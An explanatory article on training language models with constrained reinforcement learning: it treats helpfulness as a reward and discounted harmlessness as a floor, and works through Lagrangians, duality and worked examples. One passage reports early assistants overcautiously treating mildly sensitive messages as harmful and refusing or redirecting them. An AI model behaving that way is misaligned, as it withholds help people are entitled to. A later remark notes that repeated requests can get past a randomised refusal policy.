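# Helpfulness as a reward and harmlessness as a discounted constraint in a constrained Markov decision process

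## Background: training on two human judgements

Constrained reinforcement learning is one way to train a language model to be both helpful and harmless. Training aims to maximize the model's helpfulness while keeping its harmlessness, added up over a conversation, above a set minimum. This is a constrained Markov decision process. Engineers studied such problems for decades, in communication networks and other areas, before anyone applied them to language models.

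### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, someone might ask an assistant how to get limescale out of a kettle. The *state* is everything said so far, which at first is only the question. The *action* is the model's reply, such as instructions for using vinegar. The person writes back, perhaps to ask whether adding bleach would speed things up, and the new state contains the question, the reply and the follow-up. The *transition* from one state to the next is probabilistic because the model does not control what the person types. After the vinegar answer, there might be a 30% chance of the bleach question and a 70% chance of a thank-you.

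Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe language-model training as a Markov decision process. The state contains the prompt and the history of the interaction, and the action is whatever the model generates next. Because the state includes the history, the Markov condition holds almost by construction.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is the language model. Running it with one person produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions that makes up a conversation. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), define the same objects for any random system that a decision-maker can steer. They look beyond the next step because a decision brings an immediate gain or loss and also affects what happens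 later, so the choice with the largest immediate profit may be a bad one. For example, an answer about vinegar that omits any warning about bleach may be a good first reply but lead to a dangerous second exchange.

Each step earns a score. Let the reward r be the helpfulness of a reply, between 0 and 1, and suppose the three replies in the kettle chat score 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0. To add them up, multiply a score t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9 the discounted total is

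0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 1.0 = 0.8 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 2.06.

If the same scores came in the opposite order, the total would rise to about 2.10, because the best reply would come first. Three replies can total at most 2.71, and an endless conversation cannot exceed 10.

The same policy can produce many different conversations, each with its own discounted total. The *value function* gives the expected total when the model follows policy π from a given starting state. If three quarters of kettle chats total 2.06 and the rest total 1.20, the value is 1.845. Harmlessness has its own per-step score, the utility g, which is also between 0 and 1, with higher meaning safer. A vague second reply that never mentions that bleach and vinegar give off chlorine gas might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Averaging the discounted totals for each score gives every policy a reward value V_r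 and a utility value V_g.

### Scores from comparisons

No formula gives the helpfulness of an arbitrary reply, and people generally find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to put a number on either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that the AI company Anthropic used. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked one. The researchers trained a second network, called a preference model, to give the picked reply the higher score. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, using that score as the reward, minus a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Each response is one time step, and a full conversation is one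 trajectory, scored once at the end.

Getting from picks to scores requires some assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If outputs A and B have underlying scores R(A) and R(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

If one conversation has a total score of 2.06 and another has 1.06, the gap is 1, and the chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training starts from the observed picks and searches for the scores that make those picks most probable.

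It is right to model a probability, because annotators often disagree. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a large set of questions and answers with safety annotations, crowdworkers agreed on which answer was more helpful about 62% of the time and on which was more harmless about 61% of the time. Even careful annotators could disagree this often. If every pair of answers differed by exactly one point, then under the Bradley–Terry formula two independent annotators would agree in 0.73² + 0.27², or roughly 61%, of cases.

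The formula uses only the difference between two scores, which is an important limitation for safety. Answers scoring 5 and 4 produce the same 73% as answers scoring −4 and −5, so comparisons can rank answers but can't locate the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, released a large collection of comparisons on prompts that they had generated to fall into categories of harm. When Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had another language model classify responses from that collection as safe or unsafe, it classified 82.2% of the "chosen" responses as unsafe, because the chosen response was only the safer of two and often both were bad. Setting a minimum level of harmlessness therefore also requires an absolute judgement. The *BeaverTails* annotators supplied one by labelling each answer safe or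 unsafe before they ranked any, and they agreed on that label about 82% of the time.

### When the two judgements conflict

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and points out the legal risks, while the other gives a full, clearly structured answer. Someone judging helpfulness should prefer the full answer, since it does more of what the user asked, and someone judging harmlessness should prefer the refusal. An annotator who can give only one overall preference must decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the data don't record that decision.

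Bai and colleagues measured how sharply helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. They collected two datasets. In one, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. A preference model trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. If the two qualities were unrelated, it would have done about as well as chance. It did worse because what it learned from one dataset was wrong on the other. For example, a model that has learned to favour full compliance will favour the full answer about the bank robbery. As Bai and colleagues put it, "In many cases harmlessness acts as a constraint on helpfulness."

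Mixing the two kinds of judgement under one label also causes problems for people who reuse the data. Anthropic published comparisons from this work, with one response in each pair marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and other researchers have used them as safety data. Kumar and colleagues found that 87.2% of the rejected responses in the single-turn part were safe. The rejected response there tended to be the less helpful of the two, and it was often the safer one.

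Outside openly dangerous requests the picture is milder. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, had clinicians choose the better of two answers to medical questions and also rate both answers for harmlessness on a five-point scale. In 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons the chosen answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, though in only 4.0% did it score strictly lower. Most of the 46% are ties, then. On clinical questions a preference vote seldom points towards the more harmful answer, but in nearly half of cases it carries no information about which is safer, even when the voter is a medical professional who has rated both. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. (Clarity and completeness are real virtues in a medical answer, so this is weaker evidence of superficial voting than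 it first appears.)

It is harder to establish whether separate judgements produce a better model. For the same project, Ji and colleagues collected single votes, in which annotators weighed helpfulness against harmlessness themselves, and independent rankings of the two qualities. They fine-tuned three small models on each kind of data and compared every result with the model it started from. The models trained on separate rankings had helpfulness win rates 3 to 6 percentage points higher than those trained on single votes. Their harmlessness win rates were more than 5 points higher for two of the three models and 0.4 points higher for the third. However, Ji and colleagues used the single votes in ordinary RLHF and the separate rankings in Safe RLHF, a different training method, so the gain may owe as much to the algorithm as to the labels.

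### A blended score or a floor

The simplest way to use the two scores is to combine them into a single *blended reward*, usually r + λg, where r is helpfulness, g is harmlessness and λ is a fixed weight. For the dangerous request above, suppose the full answer has r = 0.9 and g = 0.1, and the refusal has r = 0.1 and g = 1.0. With λ = 1, the refusal scores higher, 1.1 to 1.0, but with λ = 0.5, the full answer scores higher, 0.95 to 0.6. The preferred response changes at a weight of about 0.89, and a developer cannot tell from the request or the answers whether λ should be above or below that number.

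Wachi, Shen and Sui note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that when both scores use the same discount factor, a weighted sum of the scores at each step has a value equal to the same weighted sum of their values. A developer who trains on r + λg is therefore maximising V_r + λV_g, so a policy can make up for a low V_g with a high enough V_r.

A weight can also enter training less visibly. Bai and colleagues tried multiplying the harmlessness part of the preference model's training loss by factors from 1 to 10. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest model but only 1.5% in their largest, so large preference models are fairly insensitive to the choice. The proportions of the training data also act as a weight. At an earlier stage of the project, many of their assistants gave exaggerated responses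 to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending professional help to users who had expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers thought training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, since "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on a harmful prompt and is easy to learn. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which meant adjusting the weight by hand after seeing the results.

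The alternative is to keep the scores separate and maximise V_r among the policies whose V_g is at least some threshold b. The developer sets the required level of harmlessness, and training determines how to weight the two scores against each other. A policy that falls below the threshold is ruled out, however helpful it is. An MDP with such a constraint is called a constrained MDP (CMDP).

### From operations research to language models

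Constrained MDPs come from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. MDPs date from the 1950s and are usually solved by dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state from the value of the states that might follow. Feinberg and Shwartz explain that this usually fails when the goal is to optimise one criterion under limits on others. When the limit is on a total, the amount of harm tolerable in one state depends on how much the policy causes in others. In 1965, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein's *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* got around this by recasting such problems as linear programs, which can include many side constraints. In 1972, Derman and Arthur Veinott published *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, on minimising a long-run average cost under similar conditions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996)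 treats the form relevant here, in which one expected discounted total is maximised while others must meet minimum or maximum levels. It shows that a problem with a single constraint has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

Many applications of constrained MDPs were in communication networks. A chapter in the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* describes the problem of deciding which calls to admit when different kinds of call need different amounts of bandwidth and have different limits on delay and data loss. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject became the standard text, and Wachi and colleagues still use its definition.

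Safe RLHF brought the idea into language-model training in 2023 by limiting the expected harm of single responses. Dai and colleagues described it as, to their knowledge, the first method to combine this kind of constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the limit to the discounted total harm over a continuing interaction.

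## The 2026 formulation: a minimum level of discounted harmlessness

Liu and colleagues define a constrained MDP by listing eight things, written (S, A, P, r, g, b, γ, ρ).

| Symbol | Meaning | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| S | A finite set of states | Prompts and conversation histories |
| A | A finite set of actions | What the model can generate next |
| P | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action | How people respond to each reply |
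| r | A reward between 0 and 1 for each action in each state | The helpfulness of a reply in its context |
| g | A utility between 0 and 1 for each action in each state | The harmlessness of a reply in its context |
| b | The lowest utility value a policy may have | The required level of harmlessness |
| γ | The discount factor | How quickly later replies lose weight |
| ρ | A probability for each starting state | The mix of opening prompts |

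The developer chooses b and γ, and influences ρ by choosing the training prompts. Users determine P, and human judgements determine r and g. Training changes only the policy π.

For a conversation that starts in state s, the reward value is

V_r(s) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

where E means the expected value and the subscripts number the steps. Averaging V_r(s) over the starting states, with ρ as the weights, gives V_r(ρ). The utility value V_g(ρ) is the same calculation with g in place of r. The training problem is then to

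maximise V_r(ρ) over all policies π, subject to V_g(ρ) ≥ b.

Liu and colleagues allow γ to equal 1, but an infinite sum of undiscounted scores can be infinite. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, give the same eight-part definition with γ strictly below 1, which the results below require.

### Why the horizon is infinite

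Most theoretical work on RLHF assumes episodes of a fixed length. Liu and colleagues prefer an infinite horizon because people may keep interacting with a model, so a trajectory can be arbitrarily long. They add that discounting fits the intuition that immediate outcomes usually matter more than distant ones.

The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the conversation continues after each reply, so an infinite horizon can describe a chat about limescale that ends after three replies. The reply at step t then takes place with probability γ to the power t, so the expected undiscounted total of the scores equals the discounted total. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses this equivalence between an infinite discounted horizon and one of random length. With γ = 0.9, the average conversation has ten replies. This reading assumes that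 people are equally likely to leave after every reply, which is doubtful, since someone who has just had a useless answer may give up or may ask three more times.

In fixed-length episodes, the best reply can depend on how many replies remain. A clarifying question may be worth asking on the first of ten turns but pointless on the last. With infinite discounted totals, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as the 2020 blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains. This helps a language model less than it helps a robot, because the model's state already includes the whole history.

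Finite conversations are enough to estimate these values. Liu and colleagues prove that stopping a trajectory after H replies changes either value by at most γ^H/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and 50 replies, this bound is about 0.05 on a scale that runs to 10.

### Reading the threshold

The threshold b is a discounted total, so it can't be interpreted without knowing γ. Since g is at most 1, the total ranges from 0 to 1/(1−γ), which gives the earlier limit of 10 when γ = 0.9.

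Multiplying the total by 1−γ turns it into a weighted average. The score at step t has weight (1−γ)γ^t, and these weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first three replies have weights 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. A threshold of b = 9.9 therefore requires an average harmlessness of at least 0.99 per step, with earlier replies counting for more.

How strict a given b is depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the maximum discounted harmlessness is 100, so b = 9.9 requires an average of only 0.099. With γ = 0.5, the maximum is 2, so no policy can reach 9.9. It is safer to choose the required average first and divide it by 1−γ to get b.

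The meaning of an average of 0.99 also depends on how people score harmlessness. If g is a yes-or-no label, harmless replies must make up 99% of the discounted weight. If g is graded, the constraint does not distinguish a policy whose replies all score 0.99 from one that gives a perfectly safe reply 99 times in 100 and a wholly harmful one the other time, because both average 0.99.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the constraint by subtracting the required average, (1−γ)b, from the utility at every step and requiring the discounted total of what remains to be at least zero. When the required average is 0.99, a perfectly harmless reply contributes +0.01 and a wholly harmful one −0.99. If all replies have equal weight, it takes 99 perfectly harmless replies to offset one wholly harmful reply.

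### A utility floor as a cost ceiling

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning measures harm instead of harmlessness. Wachi and colleagues describe a ceiling on expected total cost as one of the most popular ways to state a safety constraint. To convert the floor into a ceiling, let the cost of a reply be c = 1 − g. The two discounted totals then add up to 1/(1−γ), so V_g ≥ b is the same condition as

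V_c ≤ 1/(1−γ) − b.

With γ = 0.9 and b = 9.9, the ceiling is 0.1.

The cost version makes it easier to see how much harm the constraint allows. A wholly harmful first reply has a cost of 1, so a policy whose other replies are all faultless can open 10% of its conversations with a wholly harmful reply and still meet the constraint. The 99% standard allows this because the first reply has only a tenth of the total weight.

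To apply the floor to conversations that end, a developer has to treat the end as a state that lasts forever and scores g = 1 at every step. Otherwise, with γ = 0.9, a chat of three replies can total at most 2.71, far below a floor of 9.9, even if every reply is perfectly harmless. The cost version needs no such adjustment, because the natural choice of zero cost after the chat ends is already correct.

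### An average over conversations

The constraint applies to an expected value, averaged over the opening prompt, the randomness in the model's replies and the way people respond. Any single conversation can therefore fall below the minimum.

Suppose each reply independently has a 1% chance of being wholly harmful and is otherwise perfectly harmless. The utility value is exactly 9.9, so the policy meets the constraint. But about 10% of ten-reply conversations contain a harmful reply, as do 63% of hundred-reply conversations.

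A stricter requirement would be that 99% of conversations contain no harm at all. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* shows that if a system stays safe throughout with probability at least 1−δ, its discounted total of safe steps is at least (1−δ)/(1−γ). For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 9.9 again. The converse is false, as the policy with the 1% error rate shows. A policy could even give one wholly harmful reply in every conversation and still meet the floor, provided that reply never came before the 23rd. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a suitably designed cost can make a constraint on the expected total imply the probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent.

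Averaging over prompts has a similar effect. Very cautious replies to some prompts can offset unsafe replies to others, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls "safety compensation". Averaging also makes the result depend on the mix of prompts. For example, a model with a utility value of 10 on ordinary prompts and 9 on risky ones passes with an average of 9.9 if 10% of prompts are risky, but fails with an average of 9.8 if 20% are. The best policy can also change with the mix. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal from every starting state, but Ding and colleagues' 2023 paper shows that this is not generally true with a constraint.

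### Discounted visits and the linear programme

A policy affects the two values only through how often it takes each action in each state. The *occupancy measure* q(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. For instance, a policy might always take a certain action in a certain state at step 0, have a 30% chance of doing so again at step 2, and never do so at any other step. With γ = 0.9, that state-action pair has an occupancy of 1 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 1.243.

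Each value is then a weighted sum:

V_r(ρ) = Σ r(s, a) q(s, a) and V_g(ρ) = Σ g(s, a) q(s, a),

where the sums run over all states and actions. The scores r and g are fixed, so both values are linear in q.

Not every set of non-negative numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because the model can visit a state only by starting there or by arriving from somewhere. For every state s, the visits must satisfy

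Σ_a q(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) q(s′, a′).

The left side is the total discounted visits to s. On the right, ρ(s) counts conversations that start in s, and the sum counts arrivals, with a factor of γ because an arrival comes one step later. Ding and colleagues (2023) call these the Bellman flow equations. Any non-negative q that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. In a state with a positive number of visits, that policy's probability of action a is q(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

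The training problem is now to choose q ≥ 0 to maximise Σ r q, subject to the flow equations and Σ g q ≥ b. This is a linear programme, because the objective and all the constraints are linear in q.

A small case shows how this works. Take the dangerous request from the *Safe RLHF* example, where the full answer scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and the refusal 0.1 and 1.0. Suppose the person sends the same request at every step, and treat every repeat as the same state. Let x be the discounted number of full answers and y the discounted number of refusals. With γ = 0.9, the flow equation is x + y = 1 + 0.9(x + y), so x + y = 10. The problem is to

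maximise 0.9x + 0.1y, subject to x + y = 10 and 0.1x + y ≥ 9.9.

Substituting y = 10 − x turns the floor into 10 − 0.9x ≥ 9.9, so x can be at most 1/9. Helpfulness rises with x, so the best choice is x = 1/9, which gives a reward value of about 1.09. Dividing x by 10 gives the policy, which answers one in 90 requests in full and refuses the rest.

The policy could refuse every time and score 10 for harmlessness, but a threshold of 9.9 allows a little harm, and maximising helpfulness uses up that allowance whenever a less safe reply scores as more helpful. This may disappoint a developer who expected the safety constraint to produce a refusal every time.

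Linear programmes of moderate size are easy to solve. One with ten states and four actions has 40 unknowns, ten flow equations and one floor on harmlessness. For a language model, the programme is far too large to write down, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore adjust the policy directly, and the linear programme is mainly useful for proving results about the problem.

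The programme also depends on r and g having the same discount factor. Wachi and colleagues allow a separate one for cost, which would require a second set of visit counts. Separate discount factors can make problems with many constraints much harder to solve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 theorem by Eugene Feinberg on problems with almost twice as many constraints as states, where each constraint has its own discount factor. Even checking whether any policy satisfies all the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

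### The Lagrangian

A standard way to handle a constraint is to move it into the objective with a weight. The *Lagrangian* of this problem is

L(π, λ) = V_r(ρ) + λ(V_g(ρ) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ adds a penalty when the policy falls below the threshold and a bonus when it exceeds it. Suppose that for each policy an opponent picks the λ that minimises L. If the policy breaks the constraint, the opponent can raise λ without limit and drive L towards minus infinity. If the policy meets the constraint, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves V_r. Maximising L over policies against this opponent therefore solves the original problem.

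The *dual problem* reverses the order by first maximising L over policies for each fixed λ, and then minimising that maximum over λ. For any λ, the maximum is an upper bound on the helpfulness that the constraint allows, because the best permitted policy is one of the candidates and its bonus is never negative. In the repeated-request example, with b = 9.9, the bounds are as follows.

| λ | L if the model always answers in full | L if it always refuses | Upper bound |
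|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.55 | 1.05 | 4.55 |
| 0.889 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | −8.80 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Policies that mix the two answers fall between the two middle columns. The lowest upper bound is 1.09, at λ = 8/9, and it equals the true optimum from the linear programme. *Strong duality* means that the two always agree. (At λ = 8/9 every mixture of the two answers has the same L, which is why training on r + λg with λ fixed can fail to find the right mixture.)

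### Why the bound is exact

Strong duality is not obvious here, because the values are not concave in the policy. Changing the model's replies in one state also changes how often it reaches other states, so averaging two policies state by state can give a reward value below the average of their reward values.

Occupancy measures avoid this difficulty. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), whose theorem Liu and colleagues use, proves strong duality roughly as follows. Suppose one policy is the best for a floor of 9.0 and another is the best for a floor of 9.8, and a fair coin toss at the start of each conversation decides which one to follow throughout. The expected occupancy measure is then halfway between those of the two policies, and so are the reward and utility values. Because the set of possible occupancy measures is convex,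 some single policy has this halfway measure without a coin toss. Its utility value is at least 9.4, and its reward value is the average of the original two.

It follows that the best reward value for a floor of 9.4 is at least the average of the best reward values for 9.0 and 9.8. Since this works for any two floors and any weighting, a graph of the best reward value against the floor is concave. A standard theorem then gives strong duality, provided that some policy beats the threshold by a positive margin. This proviso is the *Slater condition*. In symbols, there must be a policy π̄ and a number ξ > 0 such that

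V_g(ρ) − b ≥ ξ under π̄.

Ding and colleagues (2022) call the condition mild because in practice people usually know a policy that exceeds the minimum. For a language model, the obvious candidate is a policy that refuses everything. Even that policy may not exceed the minimum if annotators consider some refusals harmful, such as declining to tell someone how to treat a burn. If the highest achievable average harmlessness is 0.985, no policy can meet a minimum of 0.99. In principle, a simple check is to train a model for harmlessness alone and measure how far the result lies above b.

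With finitely many states and actions, strong duality holds if some policy meets the constraint, even without a margin, because a linear programme with a finite optimum always has a dual with the same optimum. The margin still matters for bounding the multiplier.

The proof assumes that training can choose any policy. Liu and colleagues guarantee this by giving every combination of state and action its own parameter, which is impossible for a real language model. Paternain and colleagues show that little is lost if a neural network can imitate every policy closely. If the total error in its action probabilities is at most ε in every state, the error in the occupancy measure is at most ε/(1−γ), or 10ε when γ = 0.9. This bound does not establish whether a particular network is that flexible.

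### The multiplier as a price

The best multiplier, λ*, is the amount of helpfulness lost per unit of extra required harmlessness. In the repeated-request example, raising the floor b from 9.9 to 9.95 halves the permitted number of full answers and lowers the best reward value from 1.089 to 1.044. Losing 0.044 for an increase of 0.05 gives a λ* of 0.89. This is also the weight at which the two answers had equal blended reward when compared one at a time. Ding and colleagues (2022) prove the general version, in which −λ* is a slope of the graph of best reward value against the floor.

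If the most helpful policy already exceeds the threshold, raising the threshold slightly does not reduce the maximum helpfulness, so λ* is zero. Otherwise, λ* never falls as the threshold rises, because the maximum helpfulness is a concave function of the threshold.

Suppose the model has a third option, a partial answer that discusses the warning signs of violence without giving instructions, with helpfulness 0.5 and harmlessness 0.9. For a required average harmlessness between 0.1 and 0.9, the best policy mixes full and partial answers, and each additional unit of harmlessness lowers helpfulness by 0.5. Above 0.9, the best policy mixes partial answers with refusals, and each additional unit lowers it by 4. The graph has a corner at 0.9, where any λ from 0.5 to 4 is optimal.

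The multiplier measures only how fast the best reward value falls as b increases slightly, so a high multiplier doesn't mean that the constraint has left the model with little helpfulness. At b = 9.9, adding the partial answer raises the best reward value from 1.09 to 1.40, even though it raises λ* from 0.89 to 4.

### How large the multiplier can be

Training methods that adjust λ need to know how far to search. The Slater condition supplies a limit, and the proof in Ding and colleagues' 2022 paper takes only a few steps. By strong duality, the best reward value V_r* equals the maximum of the Lagrangian at λ*. That maximum is at least as large as the Lagrangian of the Slater policy π̄, so

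V_r* ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ*ξ.

Rearranging gives

0 ≤ λ* ≤ (V_r* − V_r(π̄))/ξ.

In the example with two answers, always refusing has a reward value of 1 and exceeds the harmlessness threshold by ξ = 0.1. The bound on the multiplier is (1.089 − 1)/0.1 = 0.89, which equals the true multiplier.

A developer does not know V_r* before training, but no reward value can exceed 1/(1−γ), so λ* is at most 1/((1−γ)ξ), which is 100 here. Liu and colleagues let their algorithms search up to twice that, 2/((1−γ)ξ), or 200. The doubling helps with a later step of the proof, which uses a penalty weight of at least 2λ* to show that a policy that is nearly optimal on the penalised score can break the constraint only slightly.

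The range widens as b approaches the highest achievable utility value, because the margin ξ shrinks. At b = 10 in the example, only constant refusal meets the constraint, so the margin is zero. Every multiplier of 0.89 or more is optimal, and the formula gives no upper limit.

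## A two-state example: the constraint compared with one blended reward

Even a developer who knows the best multiplier λ* cannot always drop the constraint and train on the blended reward r + λ*g instead. A problem with two states, small enough to solve by hand, shows this. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* works through it with a discount factor of zero, and Ding and colleagues extended it to γ = 1/4 in their 2023 paper.

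### One risky request

In the original example, an agent moves from a left state to a right state. We can use the same numbers to describe an assistant. In the *risky* state, a person has asked for something risky to provide. If the model holds back, the person repeats the request. If it answers, the conversation moves on to ordinary topics and stays there.

| State | Action | Helpfulness r | Harmlessness g | Next state |
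|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Hold back | 0 | 0 | Risky |
| Risky | Answer | 1 | −1 | Ordinary |
| Ordinary | Any reply | 1 | 1 | Ordinary |

This example uses the source's scores, so harmlessness runs from −1 to 1 and the threshold b is 0. On the usual scale of 0 to 1, the three harmlessness scores would be 0.5, 0 and 1, and the average would have to be at least 0.5.

A policy is defined by one number, the probability p of holding back whenever the conversation is in the risky state. In the ordinary state, every reply scores 1 on both measures, so each discounted total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. An answer in the risky state scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, then leads to the ordinary state. Its total is therefore 1 + 1/4 × 4/3 = 4/3 for helpfulness and −1 + 1/4 × 4/3 = −2/3 for harmlessness. Holding back scores 0 on both measures and leaves the same choice for the next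 step.

Let k be the expected discounted number of risky answers in a conversation that starts in the risky state. The model answers at once with probability 1 − p and otherwise faces the same situation a step later, so k = (1 − p) + pk/4, which gives

k = (1 − p)/(1 − p/4).

Suppose 7/9 of conversations start in the risky state. The other 2/9 start in the ordinary state and contribute 2/9 × 4/3 = 8/27 to each value. The totals are

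V_r = (8 + 28k)/27 and V_g = (8 − 14k)/27.

The floor V_g ≥ 0 requires k to be at most 4/7. Helpfulness rises with k, so the best policy has k = 4/7. This means p = 1/2, so the model answers the risky request half the time.

### What a fixed weight selects

The value of the blended reward is

V_r + λV_g = [8(1 + λ) + 14(2 − λ)k]/27.

When λ is below 2, this rises with k, so the best policy always answers (p = 0). When λ is above 2, it falls with k, so the best policy always holds back (p = 1). When λ is exactly 2, it doesn't depend on k, so all policies are equally good.

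| p | V_r | V_g | Blend, λ = 1 | Blend, λ = 2 | Blend, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | −0.222 | 1.111 | 0.889 | 0.667 |
| 1/2 | 0.889 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.593 | 0.889 | 1.185 |

No weight λ makes p = 1/2 the only optimum. If a developer raises λ gradually from 0, the model breaks the constraint until λ reaches 2. Just past 2, the model loses two thirds of the helpfulness the constraint allows.

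Fixing λ turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. If every optimal policy for the constrained problem is random, training on the blended reward can therefore return a policy that doesn't solve the constrained problem, even when the weight is exactly right. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the mistake of assuming otherwise the "scalarization fallacy". The mismatch is consistent with strong duality, which guarantees that the two problems have the same best *value* (0.889 here) but not the same solutions.

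The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice does equally well with any strategy, including always playing rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, and only the even mixture gives him no reason to switch. Similarly, every p is a best response to λ = 2, but if the policy is to always answer, an opponent who chooses λ can raise it and make that policy score very badly. At p = 1/2 the harmlessness value equals the floor, so changing λ makes no difference.

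*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) points out that fixed weights do work when the floor is extreme. If the floor were 0.296, the highest harmlessness value any policy can reach, only p = 1 would satisfy it, and every weight above 2 would select p = 1. Fixed weights fail for floors between −0.222 and 0.296, where the developer wants some of each behaviour.

### Dependence on the mix of conversations

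The best policy depends on the share of conversations that start in the risky state. If that share is ρ, k must be at most 2(1 − ρ)/ρ to meet the floor.

| Share starting in the risky state | Best probability of holding back |
|---|---|
| 2/3 or less | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 7/9 | 0.50 |
| 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 |

When the risky share is two thirds or less, the harmless ordinary conversations offset the harm from all the risky answers, so the model can answer every time. The request and the harm in answering it are the same in every row, but the response a person gets depends on what other people ask about.

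A fixed weight does not have this peculiarity, since the tipping point is λ = 2 whatever the value of ρ. A developer who thinks each request should be judged on its own merits may reasonably count this in favour of blending. But a developer responsible for a system's total harm has to consider how often risky requests arrive, which a fixed weight does not reflect.

The tipping point depends on the discount factor. For γ below 1/2 it is 1/(1 − 2γ), so it is 1 when γ = 0 and 5 when γ = 0.4. A weight of 3 makes the model always hold back at γ = 1/4 and always answer at γ = 0.4. Above γ = 1/2 the conflict disappears, because the harmless replies that follow a risky answer outweigh its harm. With γ = 0.9, answering is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 for harmlessness and holding back forever is worth 0. Answering would then score better on the constraint, which is an uncomfortable result of letting later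 good behaviour offset earlier harm.

### Is answering half the time a kind of safety?

Some may object that a request is either safe enough to answer or it isn't, so choosing at random makes no sense. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that it is often hard to persuade people to accept randomised decisions. If chance determines what each customer sees, it is hard to explain a decision or hold anyone accountable for it. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers can make the decisions reproducible, but they don't solve either problem.

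Another problem for an assistant is that people can ask again. With p = 1/2, someone who makes the request three times has an 87.5% chance of getting an answer, and someone who makes it ten times is almost certain to get one. The calculation includes repeated requests, but γ = 1/4 gives later ones little weight. If γ is the chance that the conversation continues after each reply, 4/7 of risky conversations produce an answer before they end. A determined person has more than a 1/4 chance of continuing after each refusal, so this figure understates their chance of getting an answer.

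The model could instead make the random choice once per conversation, answering immediately in 4/7 of risky conversations and holding back throughout the others. The two values would be unchanged. Repeating the request would no longer work, but opening a new conversation still would.

If randomness is banned, the only policy in the example that meets the floor is to hold back every time, which lowers the reward value from 0.889 to 0.296. Banning randomness also makes the problem harder to solve, because even checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this by converting a map of one-way roads into an MDP in which a deterministic policy meets the constraints only if it follows a circuit through every town exactly once. Finding such a circuit is a classic hard problem.

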